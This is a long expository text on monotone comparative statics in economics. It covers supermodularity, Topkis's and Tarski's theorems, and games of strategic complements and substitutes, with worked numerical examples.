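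Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, impose a stronger condition. They require the difference in expected utility between any two lotteries to change sign at most once as the type rises, in either direction, with no order on the lotteries given in advance. When there is a lowest and a highest type, this holds exactly when one can represent each type's preferences by a weighted average of the two extreme types' utilities, with more weight on the highest type's utility as the type rises.

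Few payoffs pass this test. If a voter of type t loses |x − t| raised to some power when the outcome is x, the payoff passes only when the power is 2. The payoff is then −(x − t)² = 2tx − x² − t², and the t² terms cancel when we compare two lotteries. The difference in expected utility is therefore linear in t, so it crosses zero at most once unless it is zero everywhere.

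## Several choice variables at once

A firm usually makes several choices together, such as how many workers to hire and how many machines to buy. One list of choices is above another if none of its components is lower and at least one is higher. Increasing differences is defined as before, with lists in place of single numbers, but it is no longer enough to ensure that the best choice rises with the parameter.

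Suppose a firm can start project 1, project 2, both or neither, so x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. Consider two possible payoffs:

- Rival projects: f = t·x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2
- Complementary projects: f = (t − 2)·x1 − x2 + 2·x1·x2

| Choice (x1,x2) | Rival, t = 0 | Rival, t = 2 | Complementary, t = 0 | Complementary, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
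| (1,1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both payoffs have increasing differences, because t enters only through t·x1. But with rival projects, raising t moves the best choice from (0,1) to (1,0), so x2 falls. The higher t makes project 1 worth starting, which lowers the value of project 2 from 1 to −1. With complementary projects, the best choice moves from (0,0) to (1,1), because starting project 1 raises the value of project 2 from −1 to 1.

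Strictly increasing differences don't help either. Kukushkin gives an example with the same four options in which every gain from moving up strictly rises with t, but the unique best choice still moves from (0,1) to (1,0).

A component can fall even when a higher t directly favours it. In an example from Sarver, the payoff is

3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y².

When t rises from 1 to 2, the best x rises from 1/2 to 4/3 and the best y falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If x had stayed at 1/2, the best y would have risen to 3/4. Amir and Rietzke describe this as a direct effect of the parameter on each component and an indirect effect through the other components. Increasing differences ensures that the direct effect doesn't lower any component, but the indirect effect needs a separate condition.

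### Meets, joins and supermodularity

The meet of two lists a and b, written a∧b, takes the smaller number in each component, and the join, a∨b, takes the larger. For (1,0) and (0,1), the meet is (0,0) and the join is (1,1). A set of lists is a lattice if it contains the meet and the join of any two of its members. If the decision maker can choose each component freely from its own menu, the set of available lists is a lattice.

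A payoff f is supermodular if, for all a and b,

f(a∨b) + f(a∧b) ≥ f(a) + f(b).

If a ≥ b, the join is a and the meet is b, so the two sides are equal. The condition therefore always holds when the choice is a single number, because any two numbers can be ordered. When a is (1,0) and b is (0,1), the left side for the rival projects is t − 1 and the right side is t + 1, so supermodularity fails. For the complementary projects, the left side is t − 1 and the right side is t − 3, so it holds.

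Rearranging the inequality gives f(a∨b) − f(b) ≥ f(a) − f(a∧b). Each side is the gain from raising the components in which a exceeds b from their values in b to their values in a. The other components are at least as high on the left as on the right. Supermodularity therefore means that raising some components is worth at least as much when the others are higher.

When each component has its own menu, it is enough to check that every pair of components has increasing differences, as Yildiz (2010) proves in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*. If we raise the components one by one, in the same order on both sides of the rearranged inequality, the other components are at least as high on the left at each step. Increasing differences then make each step worth at least as much on the left as on the right. For smooth payoffs, this means the cross-derivative of f is at least zero for every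 pair of different components.

### Topkis's theorem for lists of choices

Suppose X is a lattice, f is supermodular in x at each t, and f has increasing differences in x and t. Topkis's theorem says that M(t') is then above M(t) in the strong set order whenever t' is above t. The definition of that order is the earlier one with "the smaller" and "the larger" replaced by the meet and the join. So for any a in M(t) and b in M(t'), we have to prove that a∧b is in M(t) and a∨b is in M(t'). The two-point argument now has one more link:

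0 ≤ f(a,t) − f(a∧b,t) ≤ f(a∨b,t) − f(b,t) ≤ f(a∨b,t') − f(b,t') ≤ 0.

1. The first inequality holds because a is optimal at t and a∧b is available.
2. The second is supermodularity at t.
3. The third is increasing differences, since a∨b is at least b.
4. The last holds because b is optimal at t' and a∨b is available.

Every term is therefore zero, so a∧b gives the same value as a at t, and a∨b gives the same value as b at t', which proves the theorem. If the choices are single numbers and b is below a, the second inequality is an equality and the chain is the same as in the earlier proof.

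The parameter t can also be a list, such as an output price and several input prices with their signs reversed. The proof only compares a lower value of t with a higher one, so it doesn't depend on how the parameters interact. As Sarver points out, the parameters need not be complements, because the decision maker doesn't choose them.

If the maximiser is unique at t or t', no component can fall. Uniqueness at t makes a∧b equal to a, and uniqueness at t' makes a∨b equal to b. Either equality implies that b is at least a in every component.

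Ties need more care with several choice variables than with one. Suppose the payoff is t·x2, so that x1 doesn't matter. The maximisers are (0,0) and (1,0) at t = −1, and (0,1) and (1,1) at t = 1. A decision maker who ranks (1,0) first and (0,1) second moves from (1,0) to (0,1) as t rises, so x1 falls even though these two choices don't tie at either value of t. A fall therefore no longer requires the old and new choices to tie at both values, and breaking ties by an arbitrary fixed ranking no longer prevents one. Always taking the smallest maximiser still does.

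### When there is a smallest maximiser

When the choice has several components, even a finite set of maximisers may have no smallest member. For the rival projects at t = 1, the maximisers are (1,0) and (0,1), each worth 1. Neither is below the other, and their meet, (0,0), is worth 0.

Supermodularity rules this out. The proof of the theorem also works when t' equals t, and it then shows that if a and b are both optimal at t, so are a∧b and a∨b. The set M(t) is therefore a lattice. If M(t) is finite and nonempty, the meet of all its members is also in M(t) and is its smallest member.

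For infinite menus, Sarver assumes that X is compact and f is continuous in x, which makes M(t) nonempty and compact. For each of the n components, some maximiser therefore has the lowest value that component takes in M(t). The meet of these n maximisers is optimal and has the lowest value in every component, so it is the smallest maximiser. Similarly, the join of maximisers with the highest value in each component is the largest maximiser.

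As t rises, the smallest maximiser never falls in any component. Let a be the smallest maximiser at t and b any maximiser at t' > t. By the theorem, a∧b is optimal at t, so it can't be below a. It therefore equals a, so b is at least a in every component.

### Substitutes and budgets

Reversing the sign of a choice variable can sometimes turn substitutes into complements. *Lecture 5* reversed the signs of parameters in this way, and *Lecture 6*, from the same course, applies the method to a firm whose capital k and labour l are substitutes. If the firm is treated as choosing l and −k, its profit is supermodular. A higher price of capital favours both, so the firm uses more labour and less capital. But a higher output price favours more of both inputs, which means a higher l and a lower −k, so the theorem doesn't predict its effect. A parameter like this can be held fixed while others are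 studied, but every choice variable has to be included in the analysis.

Reversing the signs of some inputs cannot make all the inputs complements when there are three and each is a substitute for the other two. At least two of them will have the same sign, and those two will still be substitutes.

A budget creates the same difficulty through the feasible set. Suppose two goods each cost 1 and a consumer has 1 to spend, so the feasible set is the triangle of nonnegative x1 and x2 with x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The bundles (1,0) and (0,1) are affordable, but their join (1,1) isn't, so the triangle is not a lattice. Let the payoff be t·x1 + x2, which is supermodular and has increasing differences. The best bundle moves from (0,1) at t = 0 to (1,0) at t = 2. The goods don't interact in the payoff, but money spent on one isn't available for the other. With two goods, reversing the sign of one makes the triangle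 a lattice, though the payoff must then be supermodular in the reversed variables. With three or more goods, no choice of signs makes the budget set a lattice.

Larger budgets aren't above smaller ones in the strong set order either, so we can't use the theorem to show that demand rises with income. Demand for a good can fall. Suppose utility is x1 + x2², which is supermodular, and both prices are 1. The consumer buys only good 1 when income is 1/2, but switches entirely to good 2 when income is 2.

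Quah, in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, restores the result by adding concavity to supermodularity and using a weaker set order. To see why with two goods, let a be optimal at income w and b at a higher income w', and suppose that a contains more of good 1 than b.

1. If b costs no more than w, both bundles are affordable at both incomes, so they tie. Otherwise, let v be the amount of good 2 that costs exactly as much as b's excess over w.
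2. Taking v away from b gives a bundle b − v that costs w. Adding v to a gives a bundle a + v that costs at most w'.
3. The bundle b − v has at least as much of good 2 as a does. If it had less, it would have less of both goods and would cost less than w.
4. So a has more of good 1 than b − v and no more of good 2. By supermodularity and concavity in good 2, adding v is worth at least as much to someone holding a as to someone holding b − v.
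5. Since a is at least as good as b − v, it follows that a + v is at least as good as b, so it is optimal at w'.

If the best bundle is unique at w', this is a contradiction, so demand for good 1 can't fall as income rises. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier utility x1 + x2² because it is convex in good 2. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) extends Quah's approach to payoffs that depend on a parameter and to budgets in which up to two of the goods come in whole units.

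### Maximising out one of the variables

Someone interested in only one choice can first maximize over the others. Let x and y be variables or lists of variables, each chosen freely from its own lattice, and let g(x) be the highest value of f(x,y) over y. If f is supermodular in x and y jointly, then g is supermodular in x.

To prove this, take any x and x', and let y and y' be best for them. Then

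g(x) + g(x') = f(x,y) + f(x',y') ≤ f(x∨x', y∨y') + f(x∧x', y∧y') ≤ g(x∨x') + g(x∧x').

The first inequality is joint supermodularity. The second holds because g picks the best y for each x, which is at least as good as y∨y' or y∧y'. (If no best y exists but g is finite, the same proof works with values of y that come arbitrarily close to the best payoff.)

The list x may include the parameter. If f(x,y,t) is supermodular in all three variables, then the payoff maximised over y has increasing differences in x and t, so the theorem for a single choice variable applies.

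Joint supermodularity is essential here. With rival projects, the gain from starting project 2 doesn't depend on t when x1 is fixed. But when the firm picks the best x1 for each x2, the payoff is the larger of x2 and t − x2. The gain from starting project 2 then falls from 1 at t = 0 to −1 at t = 2, so increasing differences fails. With complementary projects, the corresponding gain rises from −1 to 1.

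### Short-run and long-run responses

Supermodularity also implies that a choice responds at least as much when the others can adjust too. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar principle in chemistry. Suppose x can change at once but y is fixed in the short run, and the decision maker always takes the smallest maximiser. When t rises, x rises at first. In the long run y rises as well, and since a higher y raises the gain from increasing x, x rises further or stays the same.

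The short-run response can be zero. Suppose t rises from 0 to 1.5 in the complementary-projects example. Starting project 1 alone would lose 0.5 and starting project 2 alone would lose 1, but starting both would gain 0.5. A firm that considers one change at a time would never start either.

Without assumptions about how the inputs interact, the principle can fail. Sarver recounts an example by Milgrom and Roberts (1996) in which a firm can make one unit of output, which sells for 2, with either two units of labour or one unit each of labour and capital. Suppose capital costs 0.6 and the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.2. The firm begins with two units of labour and no capital. In the short run it can't acquire capital and would lose 0.4 by producing, so it shuts down and uses no labour. In the long run it earns 0.2 by using one unit each of labour and capital. Labour use therefore falls by two units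 in the short run but by only one in the long run.

### Quasisupermodularity and the full theorem

Supermodularity, like increasing differences, depends on how payoffs are measured. Yildiz gives the example of a payoff that is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,0) and (0,1), and 3 at (1,1). This payoff is supermodular. Its square root ranks the four options the same way but isn't supermodular, because √3 is less than 1 + 1.

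Quasisupermodularity is the ordinal version of supermodularity. It requires that, for all a and b, if a is at least as good as a∧b, then a∨b is at least as good as b, and if a is strictly better than a∧b, then a∨b is strictly better than b. Every supermodular function satisfies this, and so does any function that becomes supermodular after a strictly increasing rescaling.

Shannon and Milgrom proved that this condition and single crossing are together exactly what monotone choice requires. The maximiser set rises in the strong set order whenever the parameter rises, the menu rises in that order, or both, if and only if

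- f is quasisupermodular in x at every t, and
- f satisfies single crossing in x and t.

Sufficiency follows from the proof of Topkis's theorem, with differences replaced by comparisons of which option is better. To show that single crossing is necessary, a menu of two options, one above the other, is enough, as it was for single numbers. For quasisupermodularity, we hold t fixed and change the menu from {a∧b, a} to {b, a∨b}, which is higher in the strong set order. Monotonicity then gives the two halves of the definition: if a is optimal on the first menu, a∨b must be optimal on the second, and if a∧b isn't optimal on the first, b can't be optimal on the second.

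Quasisupermodularity is therefore necessary because the menu can change. Kukushkin stresses that when the menu is fixed, choices may rise with the parameter without it. Kukushkin also finds that the condition still matters in that case, in the sense that a ranking of the options is quasisupermodular exactly when combining it with any other ranking related to it by single crossing leaves the maximisers monotone on every menu that is a lattice.

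The ordinal conditions are harder to combine than the cardinal ones because, like single crossing for single numbers, they need not survive addition. Joint quasisupermodularity does survive partial maximisation when the maxima exist, so Vives and Vravosinos's warning that partial maximisation can destroy the ordinal conditions applies to single crossing alone. To see this, let g(x) be the maximum of f(x,y) over y, suppose g(x) ≥ g(x∧x'), and let y and y' be best for x and x'. Then f(x,y) is at least f(x∧x', y∧y'), so by quasisupermodularity f(x∨x', y∨y') is at least f(x',y'). Hence g(x∨x') ≥ g(x'), and the strict half follows in the same way. Addition is a more serious problem, because taxes, subsidies and costs usually enter a payoff as separate terms.

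### One quasisupermodular payoff in between

In *Econometrica* in July 2025, Amir and Rietzke showed that the maximisers of two payoffs f and g can be ranked even if neither payoff is quasisupermodular. One payoff lies below another in the single-crossing sense if the two satisfy single crossing with the first as the payoff at a lower parameter value and the second as the payoff at a higher one. If some quasisupermodular payoff h lies above f and below g in this sense, the maximisers of g are above those of f in the strong set order.

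Let a be optimal under f and b under g, on the same lattice.

1. Under f, a is at least as good as a∧b, because a is optimal.
2. The same is true under h, which lies above f.
3. By quasisupermodularity of h, a∨b is at least as good as b under h.
4. The same is true under g, which lies above h. So a∨b is optimal under g.

If a∧b weren't optimal under f, the comparison in the first step would be strict and would stay strict through the last step, so b wouldn't be optimal under g. The payoff h may describe a situation nobody faces.

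Amir and Rietzke apply this to a polluting monopolist that chooses its output and its spending on research. They compare a tax that rises with emissions, which depend only on output, with a subsidy that rises with research, using profit without either policy as the intermediate case. Any increase in output and research that raises the firm's payoff under the tax also raises it without a policy, and any that raises it without a policy also raises it under the subsidy. So if profit without a policy is quasisupermodular, the firm's best choices are lowest under the tax and highest under the subsidy.

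Suppose, for example, that output and research are each 0 or 1, that the tax on producing is 11, and that the research subsidy is 2:

| Output | Research | Profit under the tax | Profit without a policy | Profit with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

Without a policy, production and research each raise profit, with or without the other. Profit is therefore quasisupermodular, but it isn't supermodular, since 14 + 0 is less than 12 + 4. Under the tax, production raises profit by 1 without research and lowers it by 1 with research, so quasisupermodularity fails. The theorem of Shannon and Milgrom therefore doesn't cover the comparison, but the new result does. The best choice is (0,1) under the tax and (1,1) both without a policy and with the subsidy.

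By the theorem, a tax that rises with output can't push research above its level without a policy, apart from ties, as long as profit without a policy is quasisupermodular. This holds for any number of output and research levels. It holds even in this example, where research is worth more when the firm doesn't produce (4) than when it does (2), so a tax that stops production might seem likely to increase research.

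The comparison is harder if research also reduces emissions, because the tax then encourages research too. Amir and Rietzke then assume that profit before any policy is supermodular, that the tax rises with output, and that extra research earns at least as much in subsidy as it would save in tax. Under these assumptions, profit with the subsidy is supermodular and lies above profit under the tax, so it can serve as the intermediate payoff. Output and research are again at least as high under the subsidy.

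Their comparison of a monopolist with a planner extends to many goods. The planner's payoff must be supermodular, as it is if the goods are complements for buyers and making more of one never raises the marginal cost of another. The monopolist's profit need not be supermodular, but raising the output of any good must not increase the monopolist's revenue from the units it already sells, counting the effects on all prices. The monopolist then produces no more of any good than the planner, again leaving ties aside.

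The result also requires less than the earlier theorem over a range of parameter values. If f satisfies single crossing in x and t, it need only be quasisupermodular at one value s between t and t'. The maximisers at t' are then above those at t, even if some components rise and fall several times as the parameter moves from t to s or from s to t'.

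## Games in which best responses rise with opponents' actions

Each player in a game can treat the others' actions as a parameter, so the results on monotone choice apply. Let u_i(a_i, a_−i) be player i's payoff from the action a_i when the others play a_−i. If u_i has increasing differences in a_i and a_−i, player i's smallest and largest best responses never fall when the others raise their actions. If an action has several components, u_i must also be supermodular in them. A game is one of strategic complements if every player's smallest and largest best responses never fall when the others raise their actions.

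*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists bank runs, arms races and the adoption of new technology among its examples. In a bank run, withdrawing becomes more worthwhile for each depositor as more of the others withdraw.

A profile lists one action for each player, and it is a Nash equilibrium if each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. An equilibrium is harder to find than a single person's optimum, because every player's action is a parameter in everyone else's problem. We assume below that smallest and largest best responses always exist, as they do when there are finitely many actions.

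### Tarski's theorem and the smallest equilibrium

Let B(a) be the profile in which every player plays the smallest best response to the others' actions in a. With strategic complements, B is nondecreasing, so raising some actions in a never lowers any component of B(a). If a is a fixed point of B, meaning B(a) = a, then every player is playing a best response and a is a Nash equilibrium.

Tarski proved in 1955 that a nondecreasing map F from a complete lattice L to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point, even if F is not continuous. A lattice is complete if every set of its members, not only every pair, has a meet and a join. The smallest fixed point is the meet of all x in L with F(x) ≤ x, and the largest is the join of all x in L with F(x) ≥ x. The set of profiles is a complete lattice if each player chooses from a finite set of numbers or from a closed and bounded interval.

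To prove the result for the smallest fixed point, let D be the set of all x with F(x) ≤ x. D isn't empty, because it contains the top of L. Let m be the meet of D.

1. For any x in D, m ≤ x, so F(m) ≤ F(x) ≤ x. Hence F(m) is at or below every member of D. Since m is the greatest lower bound of D, F(m) ≤ m.
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(m)) ≤ F(m), so F(m) is also in D. Hence m ≤ F(m).
3. The two inequalities give F(m) = m. Every fixed point belongs to D, so m is at or below all of them.

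When F is B, m is a Nash equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium e, each player's action is at least as high as their smallest best response, so B(e) ≤ e. Then e is in D and m ≤ e, so m is the smallest Nash equilibrium. This covers equilibria that may not be fixed points of B because some players aren't using their smallest best responses. By the mirror-image argument, the largest fixed point of the largest-best-response map is the largest Nash equilibrium.

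### Why an arbitrary best response won't do

Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1's payoff is always 0, and player 2's is a₂(a₁ − 1/2), so player 2 wants to match player 1. Both payoffs have increasing differences, and the equilibria are (0,0) and (1,1).

Player 1 is always indifferent and might break ties by doing the opposite of player 2, so that player 1's action falls from 1 to 0 when player 2's rises from 0 to 1. If both players keep responding to each other's last action, play cycles through (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1), then returns to (0,0). The map defined by these responses has no fixed point, although the game has two equilibria.

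A nondecreasing selection has a fixed point, but its fixed points may not include the smallest equilibrium. If player 1 always breaks ties in favour of action 1, the only fixed point is (1,1). Under strictly increasing differences, every selection is nondecreasing, so any selection leads to an equilibrium.

The argument for the smallest equilibrium uses only the smallest best responses. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* applies this to price competition between firms that sell identical goods. Suppose two firms have a unit cost of 2 and charge whole-number prices up to 10. One buyer takes a unit from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if their prices are equal. If firm 2 charges 1, firm 1 would rather sell nothing, so every price from 2 to 10 is a best response. If firm 2 charges 6, firm 1's only best response is 5. As firm 2's price rises from 1 to 6, firm 1's smallest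 best response therefore rises from 2 to 5, but its largest falls from 10 to 5. The payoffs satisfy the strict half of single crossing and violate the weak half. The game still has a smallest equilibrium, in which both firms charge 2, and it rises to 3 if both firms' costs do.

### A game with three actions

Two players choose actions 0, 1 or 2. Player i's payoff is a_i(a_j + t) − c(a_i), where a_j is the other player's action and the costs of the three actions are 0, 1 and 3. Moving from 0 to 1 gains a_j + t − 1, and moving from 1 to 2 gains a_j + t − 2. Both gains strictly rise with a_j and with t. The best responses are:

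| Opponent's action | Best response at t = 0.5 | Best response at t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

At t = 0.5 each player wants to match the other, so the equilibria are (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). At t = 1.5 the best response to 0 is 1, so (0,0) is no longer an equilibrium. If both players start there and respond to each other's last action, they move to (1,1). The best response to 1 is 2, so they then move to (2,2), the only equilibrium, and stay there.

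Repeatedly applying B from the lowest profile finds the smallest equilibrium of any finite game of strategic complements. The first step can't go down, and since B is nondecreasing, no later step can either. The path never rises above an equilibrium e, because if x ≤ e, then B(x) ≤ B(e) ≤ e. It therefore stops at an equilibrium that is at or below all the others. Each step before that raises at least one player's action, so with ten players and three actions each, the path takes at most 20 steps, although there are 59,049 profiles.

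With infinitely many actions, the path may never stop. If payoffs are continuous, its limit is still the smallest equilibrium, because each action on the path was at least as good as any alternative against the previous profile, and continuity preserves this in the limit. Olszewski (2021) explains in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* that if a nondecreasing map isn't continuous, a path may have to continue beyond its first limit to reach a fixed point. One example is the map on the numbers from 0 to 2 that sends x to (1 + x)/2 if x is below 1, and to 2 otherwise. Starting from 0, the path approaches 1, but the map sends 1 to 2, which is the only fixed point.

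Players can also reach these bounds by reasoning alone. At t = 1.5, action 1 beats action 0 whatever the opponent does, so a rational player never chooses 0. Once each player knows the other will play at least 1, action 2 beats action 1. In general, let b be a player's smallest best response to the lowest actions the others might take. Any action below b is strictly worse than b against those actions and, by increasing differences, against all higher ones too. So each step of the path from the bottom rules out every action below b.

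Under slightly stronger continuity assumptions, Milgrom and Roberts show that all actions that survive this repeated elimination of dominated actions lie between those played in the smallest and largest equilibria. If the two equilibria coincide, only that equilibrium survives. They also show that a wide range of learning processes eventually lead to play within the same bounds.

Play may never settle down within the bounds. At t = 0.5, two players who start at (0,2) and keep responding to each other's last action alternate forever between (0,2) and (2,0). Olszewski gives tighter bounds that depend on where play starts. In one example, two members of a team choose efforts between 0 and 1, the team's output is the lower of the two efforts, and each unit of effort costs less than it would add to output if the other member matched it. Each member's best response is to match the other, so any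 pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium. The smallest and largest equilibria are 0 and 1, so they exclude no possible effort. But if the efforts start at 0.2 and 0.8, best responses keep them between those values.

### How the smallest and largest equilibria move

Suppose that each player's payoff also has increasing differences in the player's own action and t. Let B(a,t) be the profile of smallest best responses to a at parameter value t. Then B is nondecreasing in both a and t.

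Let e' be any equilibrium at t', and let t be lower than t'. Then

B(e',t) ≤ B(e',t') ≤ e'.

The first inequality holds because smallest best responses never fall as the parameter rises, and the second holds because e' is an equilibrium at t'. So e' belongs to the set D for parameter t, and the smallest equilibrium at t is the meet of that set. The smallest equilibrium at t is therefore at or below every equilibrium at t', including the smallest one. Reversing the inequalities and using largest best responses shows that the largest equilibrium at t' is at or above every equilibrium at t.

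In the three-action game, the smallest equilibrium is (0,0) when t is at most 1 and (2,2) when t is higher. If t rises from 0.9 to 1.1, either player would raise their action only from 0 to 1 if the other stayed at 0. But each player's increase raises the other's best response, so both end up at 2.

The same feedback occurs when the equilibrium moves smoothly. Suppose two firms sell different but competing products, and a firm that charges p sells 12 − 2p + q units when its rival charges q. If both firms have a unit cost of c, each firm's best price is (12 + q + 2c)/4, and the only equilibrium price is (12 + 2c)/3, which is 4 when c = 0. When both unit costs rise from 0 to 3, each firm would charge 5.5 if its rival still charged 4. Since the rival also raises its price, the new equilibrium price is 6.

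A temporary change can also have a lasting effect. In the three-action game, the largest equilibrium is (0,0) when t is negative and (2,2) otherwise. Players who start at (0,0) with t = 0.5 move to (2,2) if t rises to 1.5, and (2,2) is still an equilibrium when t returns to 0.5.

The players are better off after moving. At t = 0.5 each player receives 0 at (0,0), 0.5 at (1,1) and 2 at (2,2). Milgrom and Roberts prove that if every player's payoff rises with the others' actions, everyone weakly prefers a higher equilibrium to a lower one. A player in the higher equilibrium could switch to their action from the lower one and do at least as well as they did there, because the others' actions are higher. Their equilibrium action must be at least as good as that switch.

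Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, cautiously assume that players will choose the smallest equilibrium. They study an authority that releases information to encourage vaccination or technology adoption, and find that plans based on the best equilibrium overstate the resulting welfare.

### Why an equilibrium in the middle can fall

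The other equilibria need not rise with t. Suppose two players choose actions between 0 and 1, and player i's payoff is

a_i(3a_j − 1 + t) − a_i²/2.

A player's best response to the opponent's action a_j is 3a_j − 1 + t, or the nearest endpoint of [0, 1] if that number falls outside the interval. Each player's payoff has strictly increasing differences in their own action and the opponent's action, and in their own action and t. At t = 0, the game has three equilibria, with both players choosing 0, both choosing 1/2, or both choosing 1. Raising t to 0.2 lowers the middle equilibrium to 0.4 and leaves the other two unchanged.

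In the middle equilibrium, each player's action x satisfies x = 3x − 1 + t, so x = (1 − t)/2, which falls as t rises. A higher t makes a high action more attractive, so each player must expect a lower action from the other to have no reason to raise their own. This doesn't contradict the monotonicity of best responses, which applies when t rises and the other's action stays the same or rises, because here the other's action falls.

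The set of equilibria therefore rises only in the weak set order. The strong set order would require the larger of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4) to be an equilibrium at t = 0.2, and it isn't.

The players also wouldn't reach the new middle equilibrium, 0.4, by adjusting from the old one, 0.5. If they are at 0.5 when t rises to 0.2, their best responses are 0.7 and then 1. Even if they start closer to 0.4, their distance from it triples at each step until they reach an endpoint. From 0.41 they go to 0.43, 0.49, 0.67 and 1, while from 0.39 they go to 0.37, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.

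In *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle* (a 2000 working paper, published as an article in 2002), Echenique proved that this pattern is general. After a rise in the parameter, learning leads players to higher actions, and a selection of equilibria that doesn't rise with the parameter must include unstable equilibria. Vives and Vravosinos state the second result for continuous selections. The result needs continuity because a selection that jumps from (1,1) at t = 0 to (0,0) at t = 0.2 falls even though both equilibria are stable. But players who start at (1,1) wouldn't make that jump by responding to each other.

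The result gives economists a reason to focus on the smallest and largest equilibria even when there are others. *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique, 2004) adds a partial converse. Under further regularity conditions, equilibria that rise with the parameter are stable.

### Symmetric games have symmetric equilibria

In a symmetric game, all players have the same available actions and the same payoff function, so exchanging two players' roles changes nothing. If actions are single numbers and differences are strictly increasing, all players choose the same action in every pure equilibrium.

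The proof is another two-point argument, comparing two players instead of two parameter values. Let u(x,y) be a player's payoff from x when the opponent plays y. Suppose that in equilibrium one player chooses a and the other chooses a lower action b.

1. The player who chooses a faces b and could have chosen b, so u(a,b) − u(b,b) ≥ 0.
2. The player who chooses b faces a and could have chosen a, so u(a,a) − u(b,a) ≤ 0.
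3. Both differences are the gain from moving up from b to a. By strictly increasing differences, this gain is strictly larger when the opponent plays a than when the opponent plays b. But it is at least zero against b and at most zero against a, which is a contradiction.

The proof still works with more than two players, because we can compare any two who choose different actions, and the remaining players' actions are the same for both.

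If differences are only weakly increasing, the gain can be zero in both cases, and asymmetric equilibria are possible. In a two-player game, if (a,b) is such an equilibrium, then (a,a) and (b,b) are equilibria too. Since a is a best response to b, and b does equally well against b, b is a best response to itself. The same argument applies to a.

The result can fail when actions have several components, because two actions may then be unordered. Suppose two partners each decide whether to design and whether to build, and each task costs 0.5. Designing earns a partner 1 if the other builds, plus 0.1 if the other designs. Building earns a partner 1 if the other designs, plus 0.1 if the other builds. All the interactions are positive, so differences are strictly increasing. But there is an equilibrium in which one partner only designs and the other only builds, because adding the second task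 would earn either partner just 0.1, less than the task costs.

The smallest and largest equilibria of a symmetric game of strategic complements are symmetric. Swapping two players' actions in the smallest equilibrium gives an equilibrium that is also the smallest. Since there is only one smallest equilibrium, the swap changes nothing, so the two players must be taking the same action.

### Strategic substitutes

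In many games, players want to do less when others do more, and their actions are called strategic substitutes. For example, if two firms each choose how much of the same product to sell, more output from one lowers the price and usually makes the other want to produce less.

With two players, reversing the order of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements. For example, if two firms' outputs are substitutes and we define firm 2's action as minus its output, a higher action by either firm makes the other want a higher action. Tarski's theorem then gives a smallest and a largest equilibrium in the new order. In the smallest, firm 1 produces its lowest equilibrium output and firm 2 its highest, and in the largest the roles are reversed.

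This doesn't work for three players in general, just as it doesn't for three inputs that are substitutes for one another. An equilibrium without randomisation may not exist. Suppose three people sit in a circle and choose 0 or 1, and each wants to do the opposite of the person on their left. Going round the circle, the choice would have to switch three times and return to where it began, which is impossible. With four people, reversing the order of the actions for every second person makes all the interactions complementary, and there is an equilibrium in which neighbours choose different numbers.

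Even with two players, the theorem can't be used to predict the effect of a subsidy that makes both firms want to produce more, because producing more counts as a lower action for firm 2 in the reversed order.

Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, show that one firm's output may fall. In their example, two firms with the same unit cost share a subsidy of t per unit, and price falls linearly with total output. Both outputs rise with t only if each firm's share of the subsidy is between one third and two thirds. Suppose the price is 13 minus total output and the unit cost is 4. Without a subsidy, each firm produces 3 units. If firm 1 then receives 2.4 per unit and firm 2 receives 0.6, the results are:

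| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the subsidy | 3 | 3 |
| Best response if the rival still produces 3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| New equilibrium output | 4.4 | 2.6 |

Firm 2 would raise its output if firm 1 didn't change, but firm 1's expansion more than offsets this.

Roy and Sabarwal's general condition compares the direct effect of the parameter with this indirect effect. Starting from the old equilibrium, every player responds to the others' old actions at the new parameter value, then responds once more to the resulting profile. If best responses are continuous and no player's second response is below their old action, there is a new equilibrium at or above the old one. In the example, the second responses are 4.05 for firm 1 and 2.7 for firm 2, so the condition fails for firm 2. If the firms instead receive 1.8 and 1.2, the second responses are 3.6 and 3.15, and the new equilibrium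 outputs are 3.8 and 3.2.

Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, gives a condition for a change in payoffs to raise equilibrium actions, which the analyst can check without computing best responses. Each player's gain from a higher action must be larger after the change than before it, even if the others have raised their actions in the meantime. For example, a large enough increase in the prize of a contest raises equilibrium efforts, while a small one might not.

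Economists could also look for an unusual order of the actions that makes them complements. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) proved, with some qualifications, that a game with a unique equilibrium has such an order exactly when best-response dynamics have no cycles. But finding the order may require knowing the equilibrium first. Vives and Vravosinos point out that most games would count as games of strategic complements if one could choose the order afterwards, and that this has little practical use. A prediction that actions will rise is informative only if "higher" means something people care about, such as more output or a higher price.

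### Mixed strategies and perfect equilibria

A mixed strategy is a lottery over a player's actions. One lottery is above another if it first-order stochastically dominates the other. When actions have several components, this means that every nondecreasing function of the action has at least as high an average under the first lottery as under the second.

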